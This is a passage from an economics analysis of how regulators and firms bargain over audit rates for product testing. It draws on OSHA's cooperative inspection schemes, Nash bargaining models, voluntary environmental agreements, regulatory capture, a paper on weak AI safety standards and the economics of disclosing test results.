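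Scholz chose his figures for illustration, and he assumes that each side learns at the end of every round what the other did, which is a strong assumption when audits are random. A firm that has just been audited can't tell whether the regulator drew its name at a rate of 0.4 or singled it out. If the firm left only after three audits in a row, a regulator that broke the cap would collect its gain of 6 three times before losing anything, and δ would have to be at least 0.69. Even then, the firm would sometimes leave an honest regulator by mistake, since at a rate of 0.4, three particular releases in a row are all audited 6.4 per cent of the time. And a regulator that audited two releases out of every three would never cause the firm to leave. Drawing the releases by public lottery, as von Stengel suggests for treaties, would remove this uncertainty.

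All of this depends on the firm being able to leave. If the rule is law and the firm cannot practically leave the market, the regulator gains 10 by auditing a release it had promised not to audit, and it loses nothing later because the firm keeps testing. The firm can still sue, lobby for repeal or hold back its next product, but these are slow and expensive. So a firm may reasonably demand stronger guarantees before a law passes than for a voluntary scheme with the same audit rate.

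### Committing to consequences instead of audits

Recent theory suggests that a regulator may not need to make a direct commitment about audits. *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh 2026) models a regulator that sets a pollution limit for a firm. Only the firm knows the strictest limit under which it would keep operating, but the regulator can pay for an inspection that reveals it exactly. The regulator cannot use fines or subsidies. After hearing the final limit, the firm can still close or move abroad, in which case neither side gets anything from production.

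A regulator that could commit to everything would place the cleanest firms under a common limit without inspecting them, inspect a middle group at random, and give the dirtiest firms limits that they reject. If an inspection confirmed that a firm in the middle group had told the truth, the regulator would reward it with a looser limit than the firm needs. The promise of this reward is hard to believe because, once the regulator knows the strictest limit that the firm can bear, it wants to impose exactly that limit. The firm then gains nothing from its honesty, which is the ratchet effect in its strongest form.

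Ahmadzadeh then lets the regulator commit to its limits but not to its inspections, and finds that the regulator can do as well as under the best policy that avoids random inspection. Firms in the middle group send a message that calls for an inspection. The regulator promises in advance that if it doesn't inspect after this message, it will impose a limit so strict that the firm is sure to leave. The regulator would then lose everything it gains from the firm, so it inspects. A regulator that can commit only to inspections never does better than this and sometimes does worse, because it remains free to set any limit.

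Ahmadzadeh's regulator is reluctant to pay for inspections, while the regulator in the example wants to audit too much, but the method should also work in reverse. A law could forbid the regulator to use anything it learned from an audit above the cap. The extra audit would still cost 1 but have no benefit, so the regulator would have no reason to carry it out. However, an extra audit might uncover a real danger on which the regulator could not then act, and few legislatures would accept that. An exception for serious dangers would make the law easier to defend, but it would also give the regulator back some of its reason to exceed the cap.

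### What can hold a regulator to a cap

Ahmadzadeh lists practical reasons why regulators struggle to commit. Enforcing a promise requires an impartial court and clear terms, and a broken promise to act at random is especially hard to prove. Political pressure can also make a regulator depart from its plan.

| Device | Who can enforce it | What happens when a new danger appears |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in a statute | Firms, through the courts | The limit stands until the legislature changes it |
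| Deadline after which the firm may release | The firm, by releasing | The product goes out unless the regulator may extend the deadline |
| Budget | The legislature, usually each year | The regulator drops other audits or asks for more money |
| Contract with the firm | The firm, in court | The two sides renegotiate or use an exception agreed in advance |
| Independent auditor | Whoever appoints and pays the auditor | The auditor needs a wider mandate to look into it |
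| Reputation | Firms, by refusing to cooperate later | The regulator can act at once, but firms may see a broken promise |

A statute offers the strongest protection against an official who wants to audit too often, but it needs a limit that a judge can check. If the law only caps the probability of an audit at 0.4, a firm audited three times in a row can't prove that the regulator exceeded the cap. The law could instead require the regulator to follow a public draw, or allow audits of at most 40 of the industry's 100 releases. A firm could then prove that the regulator ignored the draw or audited 45 releases.

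A deadline limits how long an audit lasts, not how often audits happen. Suppose an audit places a burden of 10 on the firm, 6 of which comes from delay, and a deadline halves the delay. The burden falls to 7 and the ceiling rises to about 0.57, so the firm would accept more audits if each ended on time. The firm also needs no court to enforce a deadline, which makes this one of the few promises a small company can rely on. But under a deadline the firm gains by handing over documents late, so the time auditors spend waiting for them would have to be excluded.

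A budget can limit the average audit rate in an industry without protecting individual firms from frequent audits. In Gujarat, the dirtiest plants could receive ten visits in a year. Budgets can also allow too little auditing. Ahmadzadeh gives the example of the American Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whose emission standards are part of federal law. The EPA can't credibly promise to audit a fixed share of firms, because Congress sets its enforcement funds every year and priorities shift between administrations. Firms under such a regulator have some protection against too much auditing, but the public has little assurance that the regulator will audit enough.

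A contract can fit one firm's circumstances, which a statute can't easily do. But a contract with one agency doesn't stop another agency from asking for the same records, and a firm that sells in several countries would need several contracts.

An independent auditor that makes no use of the information, and earns a fixed fee however many audits it does, has no reason to exceed the cap. But it can't control what the regulator does with the results. Ahmadzadeh points to the first phase of the European Union's emissions trading system, from 2005 to 2007. Accredited outside auditors verified emissions as the law required, but governments gave in to industry pressure and handed out so many free allowances that the carbon price fell almost to zero. That failure favoured the firms, but a regulator under pressure from an angry public could also use an independent auditor's findings to tighten its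 demands.

Of the ways to back such a promise, reputation adapts fastest to new dangers but is the least reliable when they arrive. Scholz observes that agencies under public pressure after a well-publicised catastrophe are likely to crack down on all firms, including those that have cooperated. What the catastrophe revealed will justify some of these crackdowns, but the firms may not be able to tell which.

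If a cap covers only routine audits, the firm will still count investigations of incidents and complaints in its costs. If one release in twenty led to an investigation as burdensome as an audit, the firm would accept a routine audit rate of only 0.35. If the regulator alone decides what justifies an investigation, the cap does not protect the firm.

### OSHA's Cooperative Compliance Program

American regulators have tried to trade fewer inspections for cooperation, mostly in workplaces and factories rather than in product testing. The clearest attempt was a November 1997 directive from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA 1997), which regulates workplace safety. The directive covered workplaces with at least 7 injuries or illnesses a year per 100 full-time workers that were serious enough to cause missed workdays or restricted work, but it excluded the very worst workplaces.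 Employers that did nothing would receive a comprehensive inspection by the end of 1999. They could instead join the Cooperative Compliance Program by agreeing to fix hazards and run a full safety programme. Their chance of an inspection over two years would then be no more than 3 in 10, or 1 in 10 for small workplaces that also worked with a state safety consultant.

This is a numerical audit cap, and OSHA designed it well in several respects. Field offices had to pick workplaces with a table of random numbers, so an official could not use this list to single out an employer. An employer could drop out at any time and return to the list of workplaces certain to be inspected. Employers could credibly threaten to leave because, if OSHA had broken its word and inspected every participant, they would have been paying for both the safety programme and the inspection, and leaving would have saved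 them the cost of the programme.

The directive also shows how a regulator can itself create the refusal loss. If an inspection costs an employer *k*, refusing costs *k* for certain, while joining costs an expected 0.3*k* plus the price of the safety programme. Joining is cheaper if the programme costs less than 0.7*k*, or 0.9*k* for the small workplaces.

Most employers accepted these terms. OSHA's *Job Safety & Health Quarterly* (1998) reports that more than 10,000 of somewhat over 12,000 signed up, and Relias Media's *Cooperative compliance program deemed success* puts the share at nearly 87 per cent by mid-February 1998. Because the alternative was a certain inspection, these figures are weak evidence that employers liked the scheme. Their trade associations opposed it, and in January 1998 the US Chamber of Commerce and three other groups challenged it in court. The court suspended the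 scheme the next month, and OSHA went back to ordinary inspections, with an initial pool of about 3,300 workplaces.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court struck the directive down in April 1999, in *Chamber of Commerce v. United States Department of Labor*. OSHA argued that it had required nothing, because joining was voluntary. The court looked at the practical effect and found that employers were under real compulsion, because the alternative to a safety programme was an inspection that could last for weeks and be as onerous as a fine. The programme also had to go beyond the law by taking account of voluntary standards, industry practice and suppliers' safety advice. The court concluded that OSHA had in effect created a new safety standard and should first have published a proposal and invited comments. OSHA could reissue the directive after doing so. The court did not decide whether the inspections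 would have violated the constitutional limits on searches.

The ruling rests on American administrative law, but part of its reasoning matters for any regulator that wants to offer an audit cap. The court accepted that OSHA would have had a better case if employers had been able to replace an official inspection with an equivalent one of their own. Offering fewer audits to firms that do the tests the law already requires is therefore legally safer than offering them in exchange for extra safety measures. The court also rejected OSHA's claim that the directive was a mere statement of policy, partly because the inspection plan left inspectors no discretion. The promise was believable for the same reason, so a regulator that binds itself more firmly may have to go through a more formal procedure first.

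The court stopped the scheme too early for anyone to know whether it would have reduced injuries. The evidence from similar schemes is weak. Relias Media reports that a manufacturer in the Dakota First scheme cut its workers' compensation premiums by nearly $130,000 in a year, and that a maker of prefabricated housing cut lost workdays by 60 per cent. These are selected successes, reported without a comparison group. Employers that enter a scheme after an unusually bad year would also tend to improve without it.

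Another weakness of the scheme was that OSHA chose the workplaces from injury figures that about 80,000 employers had reported themselves. It checked the records of 250 employers picked at random, an audit rate of about 0.3 per cent. If those checks had been the only deterrent, the penalty for a false report would have had to be at least 320 times the employer's gain from it. Other inspections also looked at the records, so deterrence was stronger than this, but an employer could still avoid the choice by reporting fewer injuries.

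### Schemes for firms with good records

OSHA's older Voluntary Protection Programs, set up in 1982, make a similar offer to workplaces with exemplary safety systems. *OSHA to Expand Voluntary Protection Programs without Assessing Benefits to Workers*, by the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group critical of the expansion, describes the terms. An applicant must pass an on-site evaluation and keep its injury rate below the industry average. OSHA then exempts it from routine inspections, but still inspects after complaints, referrals and incidents, and re-evaluates the workplace every three to five years. By 2009 more than 2,200 workplaces with over 800,000 workers had joined, according to the trade magazine EHS Today.

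OSHA has pointed to its participants' low injury rates, which in 1998 it put at 60 per cent below the averages for their industries. But a workplace needs a below-average rate to take part, so the comparison would look good even if the scheme had no effect. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended in *Workplace Safety and Health* that OSHA find ways to measure what its voluntary schemes achieved before expanding them. GAO's favourable remarks at the time drew on visits to nine workplaces, according to EHS Today's *VPPPA Supports GAO Recommendations for VPP*. OSHA commissioned a study, but GAO judged it unreliable, and the Center for Public Integrity (2011) reported that OSHA had no plans to redo it.

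GAO also found signs that OSHA was checking too little. GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) covers 30 participating workplaces where someone had died between January 2003 and August 2008. The programme's files recorded no follow-up by its staff. Some of these workplaces had safety violations related to the deaths, including one with seven serious violations, and GAO found that some stayed in the programme although they no longer qualified. Safety+Health's *OSHA's VPP controls are insufficient* reports a similar, later finding by the Labor Department's inspector general that 13 per cent of participants had stayed in despite above-average injury rates or citations for breaking safety rules.

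These findings show that OSHA kept its promise not to inspect in some cases where the employer no longer met the conditions, though they don't show that participants were more dangerous than other workplaces. Scholz mentions that many OSHA inspectors in an earlier study could recall at least one firm that had exploited their trust after a period of relaxed inspections. A regulator that cuts routine audits almost to zero needs another reliable way to learn when a firm no longer deserves the reduction.

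Injury rates may not provide one. Insurance Journal (2009) reports that GAO found discrepancies between the rates that workplaces sent to OSHA each year and those that OSHA noted on its visits. Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress, described a deeper problem. Inspectors often find employers' injury logs incomplete and order them to keep better records, so an inspection can raise the number of recorded injuries without anyone being less safe. An exemption from inspections could therefore lower the recorded number without making anyone safer. This is one reason the Californian study of random inspections is better evidence than any comparison of volunteers with their industry.

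The EPA ran a comparable scheme, Performance Track, from 2000 to 2009. It gave facilities with good environmental records a lower priority for routine inspections. Membership was voluntary and depended on past performance, so simply comparing members with other facilities can't separate the scheme's effect from the quality of the firms that joined.

The EPA's audit policy encourages firms to find, disclose and correct their own violations in return for lower penalties. Ahmadzadeh describes it as an alternative the agency relies on because it can't guarantee a steady rate of inspections. But firms have little reason to confess if they don't expect to be caught. Suppose a firm in the example has skipped its tests and can either keep quiet or confess, do the tests late at a cost of 2 and pay a reduced penalty. At an audit rate of 0.4, the expected penalty for keeping quiet is 8, so the firm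 gains by confessing if the reduced penalty is below 6. At the floor of 0.1, the expected penalty is only 2. The late tests alone cost that much, so the firm would gain nothing by confessing even if the regulator waived the penalty entirely.

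## How bargaining power sets the agreed audit intensity

If audits served only to deter cheating, the two sides would have almost nothing to bargain over. Suppose again that *w* is zero, so the regulator learns nothing from auditing an honest firm. Each audit costs the regulator 1 and the firm 10, and its only benefit is deterrence, which is complete at the floor of 0.1. Of the audit rates at which the firm tests, both sides therefore prefer the lowest, 0.1. Nobody knows exactly where the floor lies, so they may disagree about how much margin to add, but bargaining power would not gain either side much.

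The regulator and the firm come into conflict when the regulator also values the information it gains from audits. In the example, the regulator's net gain from auditing an honest firm, *n* = *w* − *m*, is 10, so it now wants the ceiling of 0.4, while the firm still wants the floor.

### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for predicting how two parties will divide the gains from a deal. He assumed that they leave no joint gain unused and that parties in identical positions do equally well. He also assumed that the units of measurement don't matter, and that removing options nobody would have chosen doesn't change the result. The only rule that meets all these conditions is that the parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains, where each gain is the improvement over having no deal. A weighted version drops the assumption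 of equal treatment and gives more influence to the stronger party.

The firm's gain from a deal is *R* − *c* − *ak*, its refusal loss minus what it pays under the rule. The regulator's gain is *V* + *an* − *D*, where *V* is the value of honest testing, equal to the harm of 8 that it prevents, and *D* is the fallback. With bargaining weight β for the firm and 1 − β for the regulator, they agree on the *a* that maximises

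(*R* − *c* − *ak*)ᵝ × (*V* + *an* − *D*)¹⁻ᵝ.

A slightly higher *a* shrinks the firm's gain and enlarges the regulator's. At the best *a*, the two proportional changes, each multiplied by that side's weight, are equal:

β*k*/(*R* − *c* − *ak*) = (1 − β)*n*/(*V* + *an* − *D*).

Solving for *a* gives

*a* = (1 − β)(*R* − *c*)/*k* − β(*V* − *D*)/*n*.

If this number falls outside the range between floor and ceiling, the two sides settle at the nearer end.

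Suppose first that the regulator has no fallback, so *D* is zero. The formula becomes *a* = 0.4 − 1.2β. The firm loses exactly as much from an audit as the regulator gains, so the total gain from a deal is 12 at any audit rate, and the firm's share is β. A firm with β = 0.1 gets 1.2, which leaves an audit rate of 0.28. With β = 0.25, it gets 3, and the audit rate falls to the floor.

More power than that doesn't lower the rate further. At equal power the formula gives −0.2, which is impossible, and the two sides settle at 0.1. At any lower rate the firm would skip the tests, so the regulator would give up audits in return for a promise the firm wouldn't keep. A powerful firm may instead seek other concessions, such as a shorter list of tests, and a regulator that defends only the audit rate could miss their effect. If a shorter list reduced *c* from 2 to 1, the floor would fall to 0.05 and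 the firm's gain could rise from 3 to 4.5.

Fiocco and Gilli, in *Bargaining and collusion in a regulatory relationship*, also use the weighted Nash solution to describe regulation. They argue that it gives one definite answer without requiring a description of who makes which offer and when. Its weakness is that nobody can observe β before the talks, and afterwards some value of β will fit any rate between the floor and the ceiling. The formula can therefore explain any single agreement too easily. It is more useful for predicting whether the rate will rise or fall when circumstances change.

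### What a better fallback buys

Now suppose existing liability law gives the regulator 7 of the 8 that honest testing is worth, even without a deal. The formula becomes *a* = 0.4 − 0.5β, and at equal power the agreed rate is 0.15. Without this fallback, the agreed rate was the floor, because the regulator would have lost all 8 if the talks failed and so conceded more to get a deal. Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, gives the intuition that whoever has the bigger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough.

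The table starts from this agreement, with *D* at 7 and equal power, and changes one number at a time.

| Change | Agreed audit intensity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15 |
| Refusal loss *R* rises from 6 to 8 | 0.25 |
| Audit burden *k* falls from 10 to 5 | 0.35 |
| Net value of an audit *n* falls from 10 to 5 | 0.10 |
| Fallback *D* falls from 7 to 5 | 0.10 (the floor) |
| Penalty *F* rises from 20 to 40 | 0.15 |

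The penalty would matter only if it fell far enough to push the floor above 0.15.

Making audits less disruptive can raise the firm's total cost, because the regulator uses the improvement to obtain more audits. Halving *k* more than doubles the agreed rate and raises the firm's total cost from 3.5 to 3.75. Firms may therefore be slow to help design easier audits unless the regulator fixes the rate first.

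A strong fallback wins the regulator a slightly higher audit rate, but it also makes the regulator's promise harder to believe. Without one, a firm can rely on the regulator to keep to a cap of 0.4 if the regulator's discount factor is at least 1/3. With *D* at 7, the regulator loses only 5 per release when trust breaks down, instead of 12, and the required discount factor rises to 6/11 (about 0.55). At the agreed rate of 0.15, it rises further, to about 0.77. The official in the earlier example had a discount factor of 0.72 over one year, so the firm could not rely on that official to respect a cap of 0.15 even if it released a product every year.

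The analysis so far treats *D* as what the regulator receives if the two sides fail to agree. That is right for liability law, which applies throughout the talks, but it may be wrong for something the regulator could get only by walking out. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, argue that such an option affects the deal only if the bargainer would take it, and report an experiment in which this prediction performed well against the conventional one. Suppose β is 0.2 and the regulator has no fallback while the talks last. The two sides agree on a rate of 0.16, which is worth 9.6 to the regulator. If the regulator could walk out and collect 7, it would be worse off doing so, so the option would not change the agreed rate. The formula with *D* at 7 would have predicted 0.30.

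### Where bargaining power comes from

Patience is one source of bargaining power. In the standard bargaining model, the two sides take turns making offers, and each round of delay leaves both worse off. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, show that the outcome approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes very small, whether that pressure comes from impatience or from the risk that the talks collapse. The more impatient side gets less. If a week's delay reduces the value of a deal by 3 per cent for the firm and 1 per cent for the regulator, β is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. If the figures are reversed, β is 0.75. A firm racing a competitor to market is therefore in a weak position, as is a minister who has promised an agreement before an election.

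The law also gives both sides bargaining power. Fiocco and Gilli point out that statutes often state vague aims and leave the regulator to fill in the details, which gives it power over the firm. The firm can threaten to appeal, and the regulator has to hold hearings or invite comments before it acts. The cost of replacing an established supplier also strengthens the firm. In the model in *The Impact of Voluntary Environmental Agreements on Firms’ Incentives for Technology Adoption* (Lehmann, 2000), an industry that dislikes the regulator's terms can contest the planned rule politically instead. This resembles the choice to lobby in the example, and *R* would be lower if contesting the rule cost less.

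Some evidence on bargaining power comes from China, where factories pay a pollution levy. *Financial incentives and endogenous enforcement in China's pollution levy system* (Wang and Wheeler, 2005) uses data on 3,000 factories to estimate a model in which negotiation between regulators and managers helps determine the levy rate. *Incomplete enforcement of pollution regulation* (Wang, Mamingi and colleagues, 2002) finds that private firms had less bargaining power than state-owned ones. Firms in financial trouble had more bargaining power and were more likely to pay less than they owed, while factories whose emissions drew more complaints had less power. These results come from a single municipality, Zhenjiang, the setting of the 2003 journal version, and they concern payments rather than audits. Still, they suggest that financial weakness can strengthen a firm's bargaining position, since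 a regulator may hesitate to push a failing employer too hard.

A government can also change the bargain by choosing a different regulator. In *Bargaining in Environmental Regulation and the Ideal Regulator* (1996), Amacher and Malik model a firm and a regulator negotiating an emission standard. They find that society may do better with a regulator who cares less about the firm's compliance costs than about environmental damage and enforcement costs. The example shows a similar effect if the government appoints someone who values each audit at a net 20 instead of 10. With no fallback and β at 0.2, the agreed rate rises from 0.16 to 0.24. But this regulator is more tempted to exceed the cap, and the discount factor needed to prevent that rises from 0.47 to 0.54.

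### Agreements reached under the threat of a law

Much of the economic research on bargained regulation concerns voluntary agreements, in which firms promise to reduce pollution and the government refrains from legislating. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, model a regulator and a polluter who both know that legislation will follow with some probability if they fail to agree. With one firm, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists. The promised reduction is generally larger when legislation is more likely, and it can reach the socially best level if legislation is likely enough, though it may not.

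The audit example works in much the same way. Suppose a bill will go to a vote unless the two sides agree first, and that it would pass with probability *p*. If it passes, the firm has to test and undergo an audit of every release, at a cost of 12, and the regulator gets 8 + 10 = 18. If it fails, the firm bears no cost and the regulator gets nothing. Without a deal, the firm therefore expects to lose 12*p* and the regulator expects to get 18*p*, so the threat of the bill determines both *R* and *D*. At equal power the formula becomes *a* = 1.5*p* − 0.5, which gives an audit rate of 0.1 when the chance of a law is 40 per cent, 0.25 when it is 50 per cent and 0.4 when it is 60 per cent. If the chance is below 25 per cent, *R* is less than 3 and no audit rate makes the firm both accept the rule and obey it.

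Firms can try to weaken the threat before the talks begin. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) models a firm that may first cut some pollution unilaterally and then negotiate with the regulator. If the negotiations fail, the regulator seeks a law, which is more likely to pass the more effort the regulator puts in. Suppose the law would bring a benefit of 10, and achieving a probability *p* of passing it takes effort valued at 10*p*². The regulator will aim for *p* = 0.5. If the firm has already delivered 4 of the benefit, the law adds only 6, and the regulator will aim for *p* = 0.3. The firm then negotiates under a weaker threat and promises less than it would have without the early cut.

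In the model, the firm takes voluntary measures only when the regulator's bargaining power is above a certain threshold. Against a regulator with little bargaining power, the firm already keeps most of the gains, so it doesn't need to take them. If the regulator's effort makes the law stricter rather than more likely, voluntary measures have no effect on welfare. A firm that announces its own tests shortly before talks on a testing rule may therefore be doing something useful, weakening the rule, or both.

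The threat of legislation must also deter the firm from breaking the agreement after signing it. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, notes that almost no such agreements are legally binding. If the firm breaks its promise, the regulator can only start the legislative process, so the punishment comes later. In the audit example, honest compliance at a rate of 0.25 costs the firm 4.5 per release. If a breach would certainly bring the law in time for the next release, the firm would compare a cost of 4.5 now with 12 later. An impatient firm, with a discount factor below 0.375, would sign and then break its promise. Glachant adds that lobbying can weaken the law, which makes the punishment milder.

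Other bargaining models involve trades over technology. In *Instrument Choice When Regulators and Firms Bargain* (Amacher and Malik, 1998), the firm can reduce pollution in several ways and may not favor the one the regulator prefers, so the regulator has a reason to negotiate over how strict a tax or standard should be. *Bargaining in environmental regulation revisited* shows that firms may adopt cleaner technology in return for lower fines. Such deals are more likely when pollution does more damage and less likely when monitoring is expensive. Lower fines would be a major concession for a regulator that requires testing, because they raise the audit floor.

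### When the regulator doesn't know the firm's burden

Firms are tempted to exaggerate the burden of an audit when they negotiate, just as they are under the ratchet effect. With *D* at 7 and equal power, a firm whose burden is 5 can lower the agreed rate from 0.35 to 0.15 by convincing the regulator that its burden is 10.

A regulator that can't tell firms with light burdens from firms with heavy ones might make a single final offer. Both kinds of firm accept a rate of 0.4, which brings the regulator 12. A rate of 0.8 brings 16 if the firm's burden is 5, but a firm with a burden of 10 refuses, leaving the regulator with its fallback, *D*. If the fallback is worth nothing, the regulator does better by offering 0.8 only if more than three quarters of firms have the lighter burden. If it is worth 7, the share need only exceed five in nine. When the regulator offers 0.8, some talks will fail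 even though a deal would have benefited both sides. This will happen more often when the regulator has a good fallback.

Offering the firm a choice of packages can get around the problem. Suppose the regulator offers either an audit rate of 0.15, or a rate of 0.35 together with a faster review worth 1.5 to the firm. The extra audits cost the firm 1 if its burden is 5 and 2 if its burden is 10, so it chooses the higher rate only if its burden is 5. Its choice therefore reveals its burden. The extra audits are worth 2 to the regulator, so the regulator gains from the offer as long as the faster review costs it less than 2.

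Regulators can offer such benefits. The American EPA gave members of Performance Track rewards including less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and quicker reviews of water permits (Innes and Sam 2008). An earlier programme had promised participants no relief from normal enforcement. A regulator that can offer more in other forms has to concede less on audits.

### Several firms and their rivals

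When several firms face the same threat, each is tempted to let the others remove it. Segerson and Miceli find that this free-riding can make an agreement less likely, and Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, study the problem for targets that cover a whole industry. For example, suppose ten firms face a bill that the legislature will drop if at least eight accept audits at the floor. Accepting costs each firm 3, and the bill would cost each one 6. If exactly seven firms have signed, an eighth will sign too, because its signature stops the bill. The last two can then stay out and save 3 each. But if no firm expects the others to sign, none will, because signing alone would cost it 3 without stopping the bill.

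The regulator could require all ten signatures. Each firm would then have a veto, so none could free-ride, but the firm with the lowest audit ceiling would limit the agreement. Suppose three of the firms have refusal losses of 6, 5 and 4, and are otherwise like the firm in the example. Their audit ceilings are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, so an agreement that needs all three can't exceed 0.2. Manzini and Mariotti (2002), in *A bargaining model of voluntary environmental agreements*, derive a similar "toughest firm principle", in which the firm with the most aggressive attitude towards environmental control essentially determines the outcome. *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets* offers another remedy for free-riding, which is for the regulator to set an emission target for the whole industry. In its model, when cleaner air benefits everyone equally, firms don't form an agreement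 without such a target.

If an audit delays one firm's launch, its rival may pick up the sales. Suppose 4 of the audit burden of 10 consists of sales lost to the firm's only competitor, and the regulator audits both firms at the same rate. The two firms together lose only 6 per audit, because the other 4 is a gain for the rival. If either firm can block the rule for both, it weighs the burden of its own audits against what it gains from its rival's, and accepts any rate up to 4/6, or about 0.67. If a firm's refusal exempts only itself, the rival is audited whether or not the firm agrees, so the firm's ceiling remains 0.4.

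A firm in this position would be even happier if only its rival were audited. Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* contrasts firms that volunteer to raise their own costs with firms that use the state's coercive power to raise their rivals' costs. An exempt company might praise a testing rule because each audit of its competitor brings it 4. Industry support is therefore weak evidence that the audited firms find the burden reasonable. Auditing comparable products at equal rates, and selecting them by public lottery, would at least remove the suspicion that a rival had arranged a particular audit.

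### Should a regulator bargain over the law?

Many people will object that a regulator has no right to bargain over a legal duty. Powerful firms get lighter treatment from bargaining, and the people who would suffer the harm of 8 take no part in it. Fiocco and Gilli reply, in effect, that the alternative also involves negotiation, through hearings and threats of appeal during rule-making. They quote a well-known survey which admits that economists usually ignore negotiation "for technical convenience rather than for realism".

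Economists disagree about whether this is a good thing. Lehmann's *Negotiating Environmental Quality* compares German and American practice and gives an economic case for regulating firms individually. His paper on technology adoption is less favourable to voluntary agreements between the regulator and industry. It finds that they leave welfare unchanged overall and weaken the incentive to adopt better technology.

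Fleckinger and Glachant ask whether the law should forbid such agreements. In their model, a ban hurts if the regulator is a strong negotiator but helps if it is a weak one, because firms then cut pollution unilaterally to head off legislation and the regulator can't bargain those gains away. The law has to commit to the ban in advance, since a regulator that reaches the negotiating stage always prefers a deal. For testing rules, a sensible compromise is a statute that fixes the duty to test and a minimum audit rate, and lets the regulator negotiate only above that minimum. Firms with more bargaining power would still get fewer audits, but none could negotiate a rate too low to deter violations.

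The objection about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is harder to answer. Regular private talks about audits give a firm many chances to offer favours or future jobs. If an auditor who found skipped tests would hide them for a bribe of 10, the firm would expect to lose 10 when caught instead of the official penalty of 20, and the floor would double to 0.2.

In Fiocco and Gilli's model of capture in price regulation, a regulator checks whether a firm's costs are low or high, reports to Congress and negotiates a price and a fixed fee with the firm. A dishonest regulator can report low costs as high in return for a bribe. The false report lets the firm charge more for each unit, but customers buy less, so there is less surplus to divide through the fee. Suppose customers buy 10 − *p* units at price *p*, and the firm's true unit cost is 2 but the regulator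 reports 4. The firm earns an extra 2 on each of 6 units, or 12. The surplus shrinks by 14, and the firm bears part of that loss in proportion to its bargaining power. With equal power, it bears 7 and has a net gain of 5. The false report stops being profitable for the firm once its share of the bargaining power reaches 6/7.

Firms have more reason to corrupt a strong regulator than a weak one, because a firm with little bargaining power gets only a small part of the honest surplus and so loses little when that surplus shrinks. Congress can respond by paying the regulator for reports of low costs, by shutting down firms reported as high-cost, or by tolerating some collusion when prevention costs too much. The model concerns prices, so its thresholds don't carry over to audits. But it gives reason to doubt that capture mainly threatens weak regulators, and it suggests that strong ones need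 just as much supervision. One precaution is to keep the officials who negotiate the cap away from the audits.

### When a weak rule is worse than none

Even an honest regulator might agree to a rule so weak that it does harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this can happen with minimum safety standards. In the paper, one company develops a general-purpose AI model and brings its safety to some level. A second company adapts the model for a particular use and can make it safer still. Each company pays for its own safety improvements, at a cost that grows with the square of the improvement, and the two share revenue that rises with the safety of the final product.

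In one of their numerical cases, the developer pays *x*² to reach safety level *x*, the specialist pays (*y* − *x*)² to raise it to *y*, and they split revenue of *y* equally. Without regulation, the developer chooses 0.25, the specialist raises the level to 0.5, and each makes a profit of about 0.19. If a regulator then requires only the specialist to meet a standard of 0.49, the developer can stop investing, because the specialist still earns slightly more by meeting the standard than by leaving the market. The final level is then 0.49, lower than without regulation. The developer's profit rises to 0.245 and the specialist's falls to about 0.005.

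Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard backfires in this way whenever the two companies share revenue and costs are quadratic. They also find that the regulator can remedy this by requiring 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the specialist. Safety then doubles, and each company makes 0.25, more than without regulation. The rule binds both companies to investments they would have liked to promise beforehand, when neither could trust the other to keep such a promise.

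Their model concerns safety standards, not audits. Firms in it always meet the standard or leave the market, so nobody needs to check them. The model therefore doesn't show that a low audit rate reduces safety. It does give a reason to be careful about which firms a testing rule covers, because a rule that covers only the firms that adapt a product may let the original developer do less to make it safe.

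A weak audit agreement can also do harm by displacing something better. Suppose the regulator accepts an audit rate of 0.05, and firms in the scheme can no longer be sued under a liability law that was worth 7 to the regulator. The firm skips the tests. Audits catch it one time in twenty, which prevents harm worth 0.4 on average and costs 0.05, so the regulator gets 0.35 instead of 7. The regulator can avoid this by keeping liability in force alongside the rule and refusing any rate below the floor, even if that means having no agreement.

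## How disclosing test results changes the bargain

In the sections so far, only the regulator learns the results of a firm's tests and audits. A disclosure rule may also reveal them to buyers, competitors or the public. Disclosure changes how much a firm could lose from a bad result and gain from a good one, so it affects whether the firm tests and how much auditing it will accept.

### When silence counts as bad news

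Staying silent may not help a firm with a bad test result. Golding (1982), in *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, explains why and credits the argument to the economist Sanford Grossman. Suppose products are worth anything from 0 to 100 to buyers, with every value equally likely, and each firm knows the value of its own product. If no firm disclosed its results, buyers would pay the average, 50, for any product. Every firm with a product worth more than 50 would then gain by publishing. The remaining products would be worth 25 on average, so firms above 25 would publish too. The next average would be 12.5, and the process would continue until every firm except the worst gains by publishing. Economists call this unraveling, and if it always worked, disclosure rules would be unnecessary.

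Firms can be expected to disclose test results voluntarily only under certain conditions. Buyers have to know that the firm has results and understand what its silence implies. The firm must be able to prove cheaply what it found. It must also benefit from being known as the better seller, and in some markets it doesn't, because disclosure sets off a price war that hurts even the firm with the best product.

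The first condition is the easiest to break. In Golding's model, tests are sometimes inconclusive, and buyers can't tell a firm with no result from a firm that is hiding one. If one test in four is inconclusive, firms hide every result below 33. Half of the silent firms then have no result and sell products worth 50 on average, while the other half are hiding a result and sell products worth about 17 on average. Buyers pay the overall average of 33, so a firm with a product worth 30 does better by staying silent. Even if only one test in a hundred is inconclusive, firms hide results below 9.

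Golding observes that a firm will usually get caught if it exaggerates its product's quality, but rarely if it falsely claims not to know the quality, since it can always say it never ran the test. Buyers can't disprove that, but an auditor with access to the firm's records often can.

### Why a duty to disclose can stop a firm testing

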